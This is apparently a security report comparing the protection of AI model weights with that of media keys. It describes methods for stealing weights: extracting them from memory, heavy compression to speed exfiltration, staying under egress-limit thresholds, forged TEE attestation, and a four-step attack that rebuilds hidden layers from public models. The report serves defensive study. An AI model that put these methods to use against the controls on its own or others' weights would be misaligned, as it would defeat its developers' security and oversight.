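A model's owner might try to imitate the player by decrypting one layer at a time and erasing it after use. But a player decrypts each frame once, while a model would have to decrypt its weights again for every token. A 70-billion-weight model that uses all its weights each time reads 140 GB per token. At 20 tokens a second, that is 2.8 terabytes a second, although a server can share each read among many users by processing their requests together. A processor core that could decrypt 5 GB a second would take 28 seconds per token. Erasing the layers also would not stop an attacker who could keep watching memory, because every layer passes through it as the model produces a single token. Designs that send each token through only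 part of the network expose fewer weights per token, but the attacker can collect the rest over a longer conversation.

This difference between weights and films helps a thief most on a device, where the owner of the machine can choose when to inspect its memory. On a hosted server, the weights may stay in memory for weeks, but a thief must first gain access to the server.

### Disguised weights still work

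A cheaper idea is to leave the weights readable but disguise them. The trouble is that many different sets of weights make exactly the same network. Consider two layers with a step between them that sets negative numbers to zero, a common choice known as ReLU and written σ here. For an input x, the output is

y = W₂ σ(W₁x),

where W₁ and W₂ are the tables of weights. Each row of W₁ produces one intermediate number, and each column of W₂ says how to use it. If the owner shuffles the rows of W₁ and shuffles the columns of W₂ to match, every number still meets the right partner and y stays the same. The owner can also multiply a row of W₁ by any positive number c and divide the matching column of W₂ by c. Because σ(cz) = cσ(z) when c is positive, the two changes cancel.

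Weights are worse off than keys in one respect, because many different sets of weights give the same answers. A layer with 4,096 intermediate numbers has 4,096 factorial possible orderings, roughly a one followed by 13,000 zeros, and rescaling adds more versions. A thief who steals any of these versions has no reason to look for the original. An AES key has no such equivalents in practice. One wrong bit makes the decrypted film useless, so an attacker has to find the one key that works among 2¹²⁸.

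Disguise can only help if the stolen part does not work without something else. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *ShadowNet*, put that something in a phone's TEE. Their system changes each block of weights w into

ŵ = λw + f,

where λ is a secret random number and f is a block of random numbers. The phone's fast but unprotected accelerator does the heavy multiplication with ŵ. The TEE then removes the contribution of f and divides by λ:

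(ŵ·x − f·x) / λ = w·x.

The system also masks the data that pass between layers, since an attacker could otherwise compare inputs with outputs. The secret numbers and the network's simpler steps stay inside the TEE. The extra work increased running time by 61 to 221 per cent on the four image-recognition networks that Sun and colleagues tested. Unlike plain shuffling, the system leaves a thief with a network that does not work on its own, as long as the thief cannot work out the secret numbers from the disguised weights.

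Later research has cast doubt on that condition. Shuffling and rescaling change the position and length of a row of weights but not its direction. Many private models are fine-tuned versions of public ones, so a thief can match rows that point the same way in both. ArrowCloak is meant to disguise the directions too. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) breaks it by exploiting low-rank structure, a regularity that lets a few rows of a table account for most of the others. A disguise for weights has to conceal every pattern left by training, a problem that good keys avoid because they are random.

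### Computing on weights that nobody can read

There are cryptographic methods for calculating with hidden numbers, so a computer does not strictly need the weights in plaintext. These methods differ in who ends up holding the key, and all of them are currently either very slow or impossible to run on a model of useful size.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply numbers while they stay encrypted. A developer could encrypt the weights and send them to a partner, whose machines would run the model without decrypting them. The answers would be encrypted under the same key as the weights. If the partner had that key, it could decrypt the weights too, so the developer has to keep the key and decrypt every answer. The partner can hide an answer from the developer by adding a random number before decryption and subtracting it afterwards, but it still has to be able to reach the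 developer for each token. This defeats much of the purpose of running a model inside a bank without an outside connection.

Most research on homomorphic inference encrypts the user's question and leaves the weights readable on the server, which protects the user's secrets rather than the developer's. Even that is slow. An early system, CryptoNets, took around 570 seconds to classify one image, according to Sun and colleagues. In 2024 a much improved system, THOR, needed ten minutes on one GPU to run a 128-token passage through BERT, a language model with about 110 million weights. The 70-billion-weight model in this report's examples is more than 600 times as large, and encrypting its weights as well would add more computation.

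Multi-party computation splits every weight among several organisations. In the simplest form, the owner chooses a random number r for a weight w, then gives r to one party and w − r to another. Each party sees only random-looking numbers, and they run the model together by exchanging messages. No single key exists, but the parties can recover the weights if enough of them pool their shares. In a common arrangement, two of the three parties are enough. In 2023 a three-party system called PUMA took about five minutes to produce one token from a 7-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA. Sun and colleagues point out that the parties need a network connection throughout, so the method cannot serve a phone user who is offline. A developer willing to be one of the parties would usually find it simpler to host the model itself.

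Program obfuscation would remove the need for any of the parties to stay connected. An obfuscated program would work normally but reveal nothing about its insides beyond what a user could learn from its answers. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can do this for every program. Muir calls it a mistake to cite the theorem as proof that DRM or white-box cryptography must fail. The proof relies on specially constructed programs, and there is no evidence that ordinary ciphers are in the same category. The theorem also does not settle whether neural networks can be obfuscated.

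A table listing the answer to every possible input is a perfectly obfuscated program. Muir shows that designers need something more compact, since a table for AES would have 2¹²⁸ entries. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the table would need 10⁵⁰ entries to cover prompts of just ten tokens. In 2021 cryptographers showed how to construct a weaker form of obfuscation, called indistinguishability obfuscation, from well-supported assumptions, but nobody can yet run it on practical programs.

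If ideal obfuscation became practical, the program would contain the weights and no one would hold a key to read them. Anyone could still copy the whole program and run it, which is known as code lifting. However, the owner could make the program process only inputs carrying the owner's digital signature, and a thief could not remove that restriction. This would supply the licence check that weights now lack, but the customer would again depend on a connection, because the owner would have to sign each input.

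### Trusted hardware

TEEs are the only one of these exceptions used commercially for large models. The processor decrypts data as it enters the protected area and encrypts it again on the way out to memory. For a model on a GPU, the main processor and the GPU first establish a shared key. The main processor then sends the encrypted weights to the GPU, which decrypts them into its own memory. The GPU's hardware blocks the rest of the machine from reading that memory.

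The developer withholds the key to the stored weights until the machine passes attestation. After that, only the circuits that multiply by the weights and the software inside the protected area should be able to read them. The developer no longer has to rely on the operator's honesty, but does have to trust the chip's manufacturer (Intel, AMD or NVIDIA), whose keys authenticate the attestation report. The manufacturer must be honest, and its engineers must not have made a serious mistake.

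A TEE is fast enough for everyday use. In 2024 benchmarks on NVIDIA's H100 GPU, it slowed typical language-model queries by under 7 per cent and had almost no effect on the largest models, where the GPU spends most of its time calculating rather than exchanging data with the main processor. Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation take minutes to do what a TEE does in a fraction of a second.

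The protection depends on the hardware resisting attackers who have physical access to it. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, in which they placed a small circuit board between a server's processor and its memory modules. The equipment cost between about $50 and just under $1,000. The processors encrypted the data they sent to memory, but the same data at the same address always produced the same encrypted result, so an attacker could recognise repeated values. In WireTap and TEE.fail, this was enough to extract the keys that Intel's processors use to prove they are genuine.

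Stealing a processor's attestation keys may be worse than reading one machine's memory, because an attacker can use them to forge an attestation report. A developer's key service may then send the key for the weights to a machine with no protection. TEE.fail showed that forged reports could also undermine NVIDIA's GPU protection without an attack on the GPU itself. The attacker might not have to enter the building where the model runs, because a key from any processor of the same type could work unless the developer accepts reports only from machines it has listed in advance.

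Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it planned no fix. This is consistent with their published terms. In the hosted setting, cloud providers guard their buildings, so an attacker would have to be an insider or a burglar, and the TEE is an extra barrier. The developer needs the TEE most in the partner setting, where the people with physical access work for the partner or its customer, the parties the TEE is supposed to exclude. Guards, cameras and tamper sensors have to protect against the physical attacks that the chip does not stop.

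The attacks also have limits. An attacker needs time with physical access to the machine and control of its software, and the attacks tapped ordinary memory modules that plug into a circuit board. A GPU like the H100 has its memory inside the same package as the processor, where attaching a probe is much harder. NVIDIA relied on that difficulty when it left the memory unencrypted.

TEEs on phones, by contrast, were designed for small jobs such as storing encryption keys and running DRM. On the development board that Sun and colleagues used, protected programs had 14 MB of memory, enough for nearly 900,000 media keys, but the image-recognition network AlexNet takes up 242 MB. The TEE also had no access to the accelerator, and *Mind Your Weight(s)* found that 54 per cent of the phone apps with AI models used a GPU. Sun and colleagues could not fit the whole calculation inside the TEE, so they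 disguised the weights.

Newer designs try to run the entire model inside the TEE. *TZ-LLM* (2025) runs a language model inside TrustZone, the TEE found in phones with Arm processors, and tests it with an 8-billion-weight model at one byte per weight, or about 8 GB. The designers had to deal with the time and memory needed to load and decrypt that much data, which is not a problem with a 16-byte key. A phone that can easily protect a key therefore needs a redesign to protect a language model. Some systems save space by protecting only selected layers, so their security depends on how valuable the unprotected layers are.

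### Models on phones

Most phone apps use none of this hardware. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on phones, stresses that a model needs protection in every form it takes on the device, including the decrypted copies in memory and in the accelerator. Developers often neglect even the stored copy. *Mind Your Weight(s)* found that 41 per cent of AI apps overall left their models unprotected. Only 26 per cent of AI apps on Google Play encrypted their models, compared with 66 per cent in one Chinese app store.

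Apple also leaves some model weights readable in its own software. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, collected 1,137 model files and related items from Apple's operating systems and found learned parameters in plaintext in 368 of them. The other 769 were not necessarily encrypted, since the test looked for particular signs of readable weights. The researchers sent Apple three reports about a crash and leaks of internal labels and storage paths, which Apple declined, saying the findings crossed no security boundary. They did not file a report about the readable weights, so Apple's response does not show whether it objects to people copying them. These are small models for tasks such as filtering text messages, and Apple may have decided that they are not worth hiding.

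Encryption probably gave app developers less protection than they hoped. For *Mind Your Weight(s)*, researchers selected 82 protected models and tried to run the apps that contained them. They got the AI feature working for 29 models, and often failed with the rest because the app required a local phone number or bank account. They recovered 18 of the 29 from memory, or 62 per cent (the paper gives 66 per cent, which does not match its counts). Their main method was to copy a block of memory after the app had finished using it, just before the app released it. This method alone was enough in 12 of the 15 successful cases that the paper describes in detail.

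One loan app encrypted its models twice, first individually and then as a bundle, but they still appeared in memory as plaintext. A malware detector left its model readable and encrypted the format of the inputs instead, so that a thief would not know how to use it. The researchers intercepted the inputs after decryption and worked out the format. They contacted 12 companies, and five answered. One of the five was waiting for hardware that could encrypt models securely.

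Later attempts suggest that memory extraction is less dependable than the 2020 figure implies. *THEMIS* reports trying the same approach on several apps with encrypted models and failing with nearly half. Some copies lacked the information needed to use them, and some apps decrypted their models with functions the tool did not recognise. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of the field, describes a study that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. Techniques that read memory or exploit side channels worked in the laboratory but often failed on real apps. However, the results of an automated tool run on thousands of apps are a poor guide to what one determined person could do, because that person can spend weeks on a single app that defeated the tool.

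Attackers can also use code lifting. The same review describes DeMistify, a tool that finds a model inside an app, along with the smallest part of the app's code needed to run it, then generates scripts to operate both. It can also bypass licence checks. DeMistify succeeded with 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (83 per cent) by using each app's own code to decrypt the model.

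## File size and the rate at which data can leave

An intruder who finds readable weights on a hosted server still has to get them out. Sending a file of 140 GB or several terabytes takes time and may attract attention, whereas a 16-byte media key can be sent in an instant. How much this difference helps the owner of the weights depends on how far a thief can shrink the file and whether the thief needs to send it over a network.

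### Secrets made long on purpose

Cryptographers took an interest in long secrets because short ones are easy to pass on. Few people in the 1990s could send a friend a whole film, but anyone could read out a key over the telephone, and the friend could get the encrypted film from the publisher. Dwork, Lotspiech and Naor (1996), in *Digital Signets*, proposed a way to discourage this. The publisher encrypts the work under a very long key and gives each customer a short number called a signet, calculated from something the customer would rather not share, such as a credit card number. The customer's machine combines the signet, the card number and some published data to produce the long key. A friend can't use the signet without the card number. The customer can send the long key instead, but that takes a connection about as fast as the one that delivered the work.

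The scheme depends on what Dwork and colleagues called incompressible functions, whose long outputs nobody can replace with a shorter message. They did not claim to protect the content itself, and wrote that without tamper-proof hardware, cryptography cannot stop a buyer from capturing the decrypted content and passing it on.

In 2013 Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of the RSA cipher, suggested making secrets large to protect them from intruders as well as dishonest customers. He assumed that undetectable malware was already inside the computer but had only "a very, very narrow pipeline to the outside world". *IBE with Incompressible Master Secret and Small Identity Secrets* (Sekar, Döttling and colleagues, 2022) quotes his proposal to turn "all the small data" into big data. He said Coca-Cola's secret should occupy a terabyte rather than a kilobyte. Padding the recipe with zeros would not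 help, because the malware could send the recipe without them, so the extra data must be something the thief needs.

The bounded retrieval model, which cryptographers had been developing since the mid-2000s, makes this requirement precise. The intruder may read the whole key, calculate anything from it and send out the result, as long as the result is shorter than some limit. The encryption must stay secure afterwards, and it must be fast, so it can read only a tiny part of the key for each message.

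Bellare, Kane and Rogaway (2016), in *Big-Key Symmetric Encryption*, designed a practical scheme of this kind. It works as follows:

1. The sender picks a random number and uses it to choose, say, 500 positions in a key a terabyte long.
2. The sender reads the 500 bits at those positions and mixes them, together with the random number, into an ordinary short key.
3. The sender encrypts the message with the short key and sends it along with the random number.

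The receiver has the same long key, so it needs only the random number to repeat the first two steps. An eavesdropper can also work out the positions, but still needs the bits stored there.

The central result, the subkey prediction lemma, limits how well an intruder who has already sent out part of the key can guess all 500 bits. An intruder who has sent out half as many bits as the key contains can get about 89 per cent of the key right by using an error-correcting code, a method of storing data so that small errors can be corrected. Used in reverse, the code packs an approximation of the entire key into half the space. Copying half the key and guessing the rest would get only 75 per cent right. Bellare and colleagues proved that no strategy does noticeably better than 89 per cent, so the chance of getting all 500 bits right is 0.89⁵⁰⁰, or about one in 2⁸⁴. If the intruder has sent out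 only a tenth of the key's length, the chance falls to about one in 2²⁷⁴.

Making a key long does not stop an intruder from using it on the computer where it is stored. Malware can forge a message there and send out only the forgery, which is short. Similarly, an intruder on a model server can run the model there and send out its answers to a few questions, which take up only kilobytes.

### An approximate key and an approximate model

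A large model's weights already have the size that Shamir wanted, without padding. But an 89 per cent accurate copy of a random key is worthless, while a model may work almost as well as the original even if all its weights are slightly wrong, a tolerance that quantisation relies on. Training also leaves patterns in the weights that a compression program can exploit, whereas designers make a long key random to avoid such patterns.

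A longer media key takes up only a little more storage, because the scheme reads only a few hundred bits at a time. AI companies, however, work hard to shrink weight files, because larger files use scarce accelerator memory and slow every answer. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites RAND's observation that companies commonly serve models at a half or a quarter of their original size. A thief who finds such a copy has less data to send, and the owner's engineers have already checked that it works.

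### How long a model takes to leave

A simple formula gives the time a thief needs:

T = S × c / r,

where S is the size of the file, c is the fraction that remains after compression, and r is the amount of data that the thief can send out each day without anyone noticing. Brown and colleagues use an example roughly the size of GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights at two bytes each, or 3.6 TB. If the thief can send 10 GB a day (an invented figure), the uncompressed file takes 360 days. Compressing it 16-fold reduces that to 22.5 days, and compressing it 100-fold reduces it to 3.6 days.

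The longer the transfer lasts, the more chances the owner has to catch it. If the chance of detection is p each day, independently of other days, the thief finishes unnoticed with probability

(1 − p)ᵀ.

| Chance of detection per day | Uncompressed, 360 days | 16-fold, 22.5 days | 100-fold, 3.6 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 70% | 98% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 3% | 80% | 96% |
| 10% | practically nil | 9% | 68% |

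Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1 per cent daily chance of detection, but stress that the value depends heavily on circumstances. RAND states that most intrusions by state groups go undiscovered for years. If half of them remain hidden for at least one year, the daily chance is about 0.2 per cent or less, which is in a similar range. With detection that poor, an attacker has a fair chance of extracting even the uncompressed model. A larger file takes longer to extract, but the extra time helps the owner only if they are monitoring for theft.

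Limiting the rate at which data can leave does not protect a media key, because the key is only 16 bytes. At 10 GB a day, it would leave in about a seventh of a millisecond. To keep a thief from extracting the whole key for 360 days, the owner would have to limit the transfer to about one bit every three days, and even then the thief could write the key on paper.

The formula treats r and p as separate, although a thief who sends more each day is probably easier to notice, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose p rises in proportion to r, so that p = kr for some constant k. When p is small, the chance of success is then approximately

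e^(−pT) = e^(−kr × Sc/r) = e^(−kSc).

The rate cancels out, so going slowly no longer helps the thief. The thief can improve the odds only by sending less data, which makes compression more important. Real monitoring probably works differently, with alarms that go off only when the rate exceeds a threshold. A patient thief then stays just under the threshold, and the owner's best response is to lower it.

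The calculation also leaves out the work of compressing the file, which takes a good deal of computing on the owner's servers. Unusual activity there could expose the thief before much data has left. Brown and colleagues suggest that a thief could process the file in small portions to make the activity less obvious.

### How small the file can get

A thief can compress a model more than engineers who need the compressed version to run quickly, because the thief can unpack it and train it further before using it. Brown and colleagues tested how much more compression this allows. Their method sorts small groups of weights into clusters and replaces each group with a short reference to a typical member of its cluster. It then does the same for the errors that remain, up to four times. After unpacking the model, they trained it on ordinary text and sample instructions to restore the abilities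 that compression had damaged.

They tested this on two open models from Alibaba, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have about 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. They compared it with AQLM, a leading quantisation method for models in ordinary use. The scores are percentages on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, on which random guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | Compression | Score, new method | Score, AQLM |
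|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | none | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | none | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| | about 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 | 34.0 |

At 1.15 bits per weight, the smaller model lost only 1.6 points, while AQLM reduced its score to chance level. Brown and colleagues describe this as 16-fold compression, but going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. Most of what the model had learned survived in the compressed file. Retraining alone does not explain the result, because a model given the same training from random weights scored 25.6.

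But the exam may understate the damage. Brown and colleagues also measured how well the model predicted ordinary web text. At 1.15 bits, its average error rose from 3.28 to 3.69 on a logarithmic scale, which is equivalent to having about one and a half times as many equally likely next tokens as before. A thief who wanted long, reliable work from the model might notice this more than someone who gave it multiple-choice questions.

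The larger model fared much worse. At about 1.5 bits per weight it lost 22 points, nearly half of its advantage over guessing, and scored below the unmodified 1.5-billion-weight model. A thief would do better to download that smaller model, which is free. The comparison between the two compressed models is unfair to the larger one, which received 50 million tokens of repair training while the smaller one received a billion. More training might have closed much of the gap, but the experiment does not show whether it would.

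Claims of 100-fold compression have weaker support. Brown and colleagues compressed Meta's Llama-3-70B 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per weight, and found that the unpacked weights were still close to the originals. They lacked the computing resources to test whether the compressed model could answer questions. In Pythia, a family of open research models, keeping the weights close to the originals was easier for larger models, so they suggested that the largest models may be the easiest to compress.

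Average distance between weights is a poor guide to whether a model works. A shuffled network gives the same answers even though nearly every weight has moved. A small average error can also ruin a network if it falls on the weights that matter most, and the error can look small just because the weights are small numbers, unless the researcher adjusts for that. In the 3.6 TB example, the 22.5-day figure is an extrapolation from a very small model to a very large one, and the 3.6-day figure depends on a result that nobody has tested in use.

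If the owner already stores each weight in four bits, the file in the example is 900 GB, and compressing it to 1.15 bits per weight shrinks it only about 3.5-fold. The thief still has to send about 259 GB, the same as when starting from the larger file.

Brown and colleagues also looked for ways to make the weights harder to take. They trained a model with a penalty on the patterns that compression exploits, which made it only 3 to 10 per cent more costly to compress. In the example, the thief would need a day or two longer. (They had more success with hidden marks that identify a stolen copy.)

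The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris suggested another defence, which uses the fact that many sets of weights produce the same network. The owner periodically replaces the weights on the server with an equivalent set, so that a piece taken on Monday does not fit a piece taken on Tuesday. With daily changes and 16-fold compression, a thief would have to send 225 GB in a day to get a matching set. But the thief can convert each piece to a standard form and fit the pieces together. Brown and colleagues did this for one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B. They placed it in a smaller model from the same family, where a few dozen steps of training made it work. Recovering all the layers at once proved much harder, so the defence may still hinder a thief somewhat.

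### Egress limits in use

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a protected network in a given time, which reduces r in the formula. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used. Most other defences work only against the attacks their designers had in mind. An egress limit provides this guarantee only if it covers every route out and an intruder who controls the network cannot raise it.

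Anthropic introduced such limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as preliminary and experimental, unlike more familiar measures such as requiring a second person to approve access to the weights. The company hoped eventually to set the limits so low that an intruder who had broken through most of the other defences would still find it very hard to remove a model before someone noticed. It gave no figure for the limit. It reported that setting one had already been useful because staff first had to find out what data was leaving and why. It also said that it might one day have to move the weights to a network with no outside connection.

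The limits were still in place in 2026. In a risk report that February, Anthropic listed them first among ten notable controls and described the weights they protect as "multi-terabyte". The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that they were also among the ten controls in the next such report, but that Anthropic had blacked out its caveats on six of the ten without indicating which six. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a stricter rule, under which its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. Staff must approve a connection before any data can use it, though approved connections still need limits of their own. Anthropic had also reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights.

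Throughout this period, Anthropic did not intend these protections to stop the strongest attackers, including state programmes that specifically target the company and insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic states that no developer of frontier models can currently keep out the most capable states. An egress limit should hinder any thief who uses the network, but Anthropic does not promise that its own limit would stop one with a government's resources.

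Any limit on outgoing data must be high enough to let customers receive their answers. Brown and colleagues assume that a service has 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text, or about 30 kilobytes. That adds up to 3 TB a day, nearly the size of the whole model in the example. If each user also receives one picture, the total rises to about 150 TB. A limit on the service as a whole would therefore do little to prevent theft of the weights.

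A limit on each running copy of the model can be much lower. Suppose 10,000 copies share the work (another invented number). Each needs to send out only 300 megabytes of text a day. Even if a thief could use that whole allowance, removing the full 3.6 TB through one copy would take nearly 33 years. With 16-fold compression it would take about two years, and with 100-fold compression about four months. The thief can shorten this by taking over more copies, so the owner also has to keep an intruder on one server from reaching the others.

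The limit on outgoing data would have to be far looser if the same servers also sent pictures, sound and video, since half an hour of video is over a gigabyte. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce these media. The connection to the language model's servers then carries little more than text, although this protects only the language model.

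Compression can help the defender too, because text can be compressed further than weights. Rinberg and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, used a small language model to compress a larger model's output. Words that the small model predicts as likely take very few bits to record. With versions of the small model trained on particular subjects, they reduced the text to about a tenth of its size as tokens, without changing a word. When the large model first rewrote its answer more briefly, this fell to about 3 or 4 per cent. A computer outside the protected network would expand the text for the customer. If the owner then lowered the egress limit tenfold, stealing the weights would take ten times as long, which would cancel most of the time a thief could save by compressing them 14-fold.

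Another experiment reduced the data leaving the protected network much further. A small model, Claude Haiku, drafted an answer and asked the larger Claude Opus ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only ten bits had to leave the network. Haiku then revised its draft. This corrected 23 to 72 per cent of the answers that Haiku had got wrong and Opus could get right on easier sets of problems, and 7 to 38 per cent on harder sets.

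Much of the improvement came from making Haiku check its own work. On one set of school mathematics problems, Haiku corrected 19 per cent of its errors when it answered its own questions and 23 per cent when Opus answered them. On a set of competition problems, it did slightly better without Opus. An owner could use this method to keep a very dangerous model behind a connection that lets out very little data, but customers would get much less than the model's full benefit. The method also works mainly for questions with definite answers.

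### What a thief needs to run the model

Size makes weights harder to use as well as harder to move. Any laptop can decrypt a film with a stolen title key, but the model in the example, at two bytes per weight, fills 45 accelerators with 80 GB of memory each and needs more memory for the text it is processing. At four bits per weight, it takes up 900 GB, which fits on a single server with eight NVIDIA H200 accelerators of 141 GB each, with some memory left over. Google already sells a full version of Gemini that runs on one eight-GPU server, so a leading model does not necessarily need a data centre if it serves only one organisation.

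Such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars, which is more than a hobbyist could afford but within the million-dollar budget that RAND assigns to a criminal group or industrial spies. A thief could also rent one for $24 an hour, assuming eight accelerators at $3 an hour each, although the rental company might notice what its customer was running.

A patient thief could run the model on an ordinary server, which can have a terabyte or more of main memory and read a few hundred gigabytes a second from it. If the model uses every weight for each token, reading 900 GB at 300 GB a second takes three seconds per token, so a thousand-token answer would take 50 minutes. A model that uses a tenth of its weights for each token would take about five minutes. Both speeds are too low for a business but might be enough for someone who wants help with one dangerous project.

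Heavier compression lets a thief get the file out sooner but leaves more work to do afterward. A four-bit copy should run without repairs, but extracting it at 10 GB a day takes 90 days. A copy at 1.15 bits takes 26 days but then needs retraining. A common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 360 accelerators with 80 GB each for the example model.

The cost depends on how much repair a large model needs, which no experiment has measured. By a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. If a billion tokens are enough, as they were for Qwen2-1.5B, and an accelerator performs 400 trillion operations a second, the repair takes about 7,500 accelerator-hours and costs about $22,500. But Qwen2-1.5B received about two tokens for every three weights. If the number of tokens needed grows in proportion to the model's size, the thief needs 1.2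 trillion tokens, and the cost rises to about $27 million. That is still less than the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4, but only a state or a large company would be likely to pay it. Models that use only part of the network for each token would cost less to repair in either case.

These hardware requirements keep out casual copiers more than determined thieves. They also shrink as accelerators gain memory and engineers find ways to run models with less memory, while a stolen file stays the same size. Anthropic treats the thief's ability to run the weights elsewhere as the main danger. On outside machines, the thief can query the model for as long as necessary, without the company's monitoring or safeguards.

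### When the file does not have to cross the network

Brown and colleagues exclude anyone who can plug in a drive. A pocket-sized portable drive can hold 3.6 TB, and copying that much at one gigabyte a second takes an hour. An egress limit doesn't affect this kind of copying. OpenAI's weights were reportedly carried to Los Alamos in briefcases, so moving a frontier model by hand is evidently practical. Against an insider with physical access, the owner has to rely on blocked ports, searches at the door, rules that require two people to be present, and hardware that keeps the weights encrypted outside the processor.

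Legitimate transfers can also make theft harder to notice. Developers send large files between clusters during training and whenever they release a new model, so a few extra terabytes may not stand out. A limit on outgoing data at the edge of the protected network helps only if the weights stay inside that network. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to defend as it adds computing capacity from several providers whose security varies.

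When a developer offers its model through a partner, another organisation usually runs the network. By February 2026, Anthropic's models were available directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In 2025, Anthropic required partners to have security controls equivalent to its own. It gave nine examples, including access approval, audit logs and protection against insiders. It did not mention egress limits, but it did not present the list as complete.

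Limits also have to be coordinated across sites. If 10 GB a day can leave each of 20 partner sites unnoticed, a thief with access to all of them could take a different part of the model from each and have the full 3.6 TB in 18 days, instead of the 360 days it would take from one site. Breaking into 20 organisations is difficult, but less so if they all run the same flawed software.

A server with no outside connection, such as one running the air-gapped version of Gemini, prevents theft over the network. It doesn't prevent theft by people with physical access to the machine, and the size of the file hinders them only slightly.

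Encryption can remove the advantage of size. A partner that receives encrypted weights from a developer already has the bulk of the data and lacks only a short key. The same is true of a thief who finds an encrypted backup on a poorly guarded storage system. An egress limit elsewhere cannot stop a 16-byte key from leaving, so the developer then depends on keeping the key secret, as a film studio does. To benefit from size, the developer has to guard encrypted copies almost as carefully as readable ones.

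File size gives almost no protection to weights stored on a user's device, because the file is already there and has to be small enough to fit. The 1.78 GB copy of Gemini Nano would take 18 seconds to move to a memory stick at 100 megabytes a second. Sekar and colleagues point out that very long keys have the same weakness, because the user has to keep the entire key on every device, so losing one phone exposes all of it. A terabyte-long key would also fill the phone's storage.

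## The value of an incomplete copy

If an alarm cuts off a transfer halfway, the thief has half a file. Let V(f) be the value of a copy that contains a fraction f of the original, where V = 0 means the copy is worthless and V = 1 means it is as good as the whole. The shape of V(f) is very different for keys, films and weights.

### Half a key, half a film, half a model

For a random 128-bit key, V(f) is close to a step. Someone who knows 64 of the bits still has 2⁶⁴ candidates for the rest, and a machine that tests a billion keys a second would take up to 585 years to try them all. Each further known bit halves the work, so knowing another 24 bits would cut the search to 18 minutes. The step therefore comes somewhat before the last bit, and an attacker who can afford more machines needs fewer bits to reach it. With 100,000 such machines, the search for 64 missing bits takes about two days.

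A film loses value gradually as the copy gets worse or less complete. For decades, pirates have sold camcorder recordings made in cinemas, despite the poor picture and audience noise, because some people would rather see a bad copy now than a good one later. A copy missing the last twenty minutes is irritating but still contains most of the film. However, nobody can work out one half of a film from the other.

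An incomplete copy of a model may contain every weight at reduced precision, like the picture in a cinema recording, or it may lack some weights altogether. In the first case, the copy's value rises steeply with the amount of information copied. Brown and colleagues compressed a 1.5-billion-weight model to one twenty-eighth of its original size, and after retraining the copy kept about three quarters of the original's advantage over guessing. The value of a copy with missing weights is harder to predict, because each layer works on the output of the one before, and a gap in the middle can make the output of every later layer meaningless.

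A thief with a choice would take a rough copy of the whole model. The compression method that Brown and colleagues used records a coarse version of the weights and then adds corrections, so a thief could send the coarse version first and still have a rough copy of the whole model if an alarm stopped the rest. Parts are more likely to be missing when the thief has less control, for example after reaching only some of the servers. A large model is split across several accelerators, each holding either a few whole layers or a strip of every layer, so someone who reads one accelerator's memory gets only those layers or strips. Developers sometimes deliberately leave parts out of the copies they put on phones and desktop computers.

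### Hiding only the important layers

*TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that running a whole model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) on an ordinary computer can make it up to 50 times slower. Many researchers have therefore proposed putting only the most valuable part of the model in the TEE and running the rest on an unprotected GPU. They took the idea from ordinary software, where programmers keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, inside the TEE and run everything else outside. This works well for keys because the exposed part of the program does not help anyone guess the key.

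Weights are different if the developer made the model by fine-tuning a public one, because the thief can download the same public model and use it to fill the gaps. The attack that Li and colleagues tested has four steps:

1. The attacker works out the network's architecture from the exposed part and the model's answers.
2. The attacker downloads a public model with the same or an equivalent architecture.
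3. The attacker copies the exposed private weights into the matching places in the public model.
4. The attacker asks the protected model to label a few examples, fewer than 1 per cent of the number in its training data, and fine-tunes the patched model on the answers.

Li and colleagues tried this on five designs, each representing a different way of choosing what to hide. They used all 20 combinations of five image-recognition networks and four sets of pictures. For comparison, they also tested a "black-box" case, in which the attacker had the public model and the labelled examples but none of the private weights. The table shows the accuracy of the stolen copy for one combination (the network ResNet18, sorting pictures into 100 categories) and the average over all 20 as a multiple of the black-box result.

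| What the TEE hides | Accuracy, ResNet18 | Average, black box = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.6% | 4.57 |
| The last layer | 70.1% | 4.27 |
| The first four layers | 78.0% | 4.10 |
| The largest 1% of weights | 74.8% | 3.85 |
| A random 20% of layers | 79.3% | 4.20 |
| Non-linear steps, with the other weights disguised | 78.5% | 4.56 |
| Everything (black box) | 15.4% | 1.00 |

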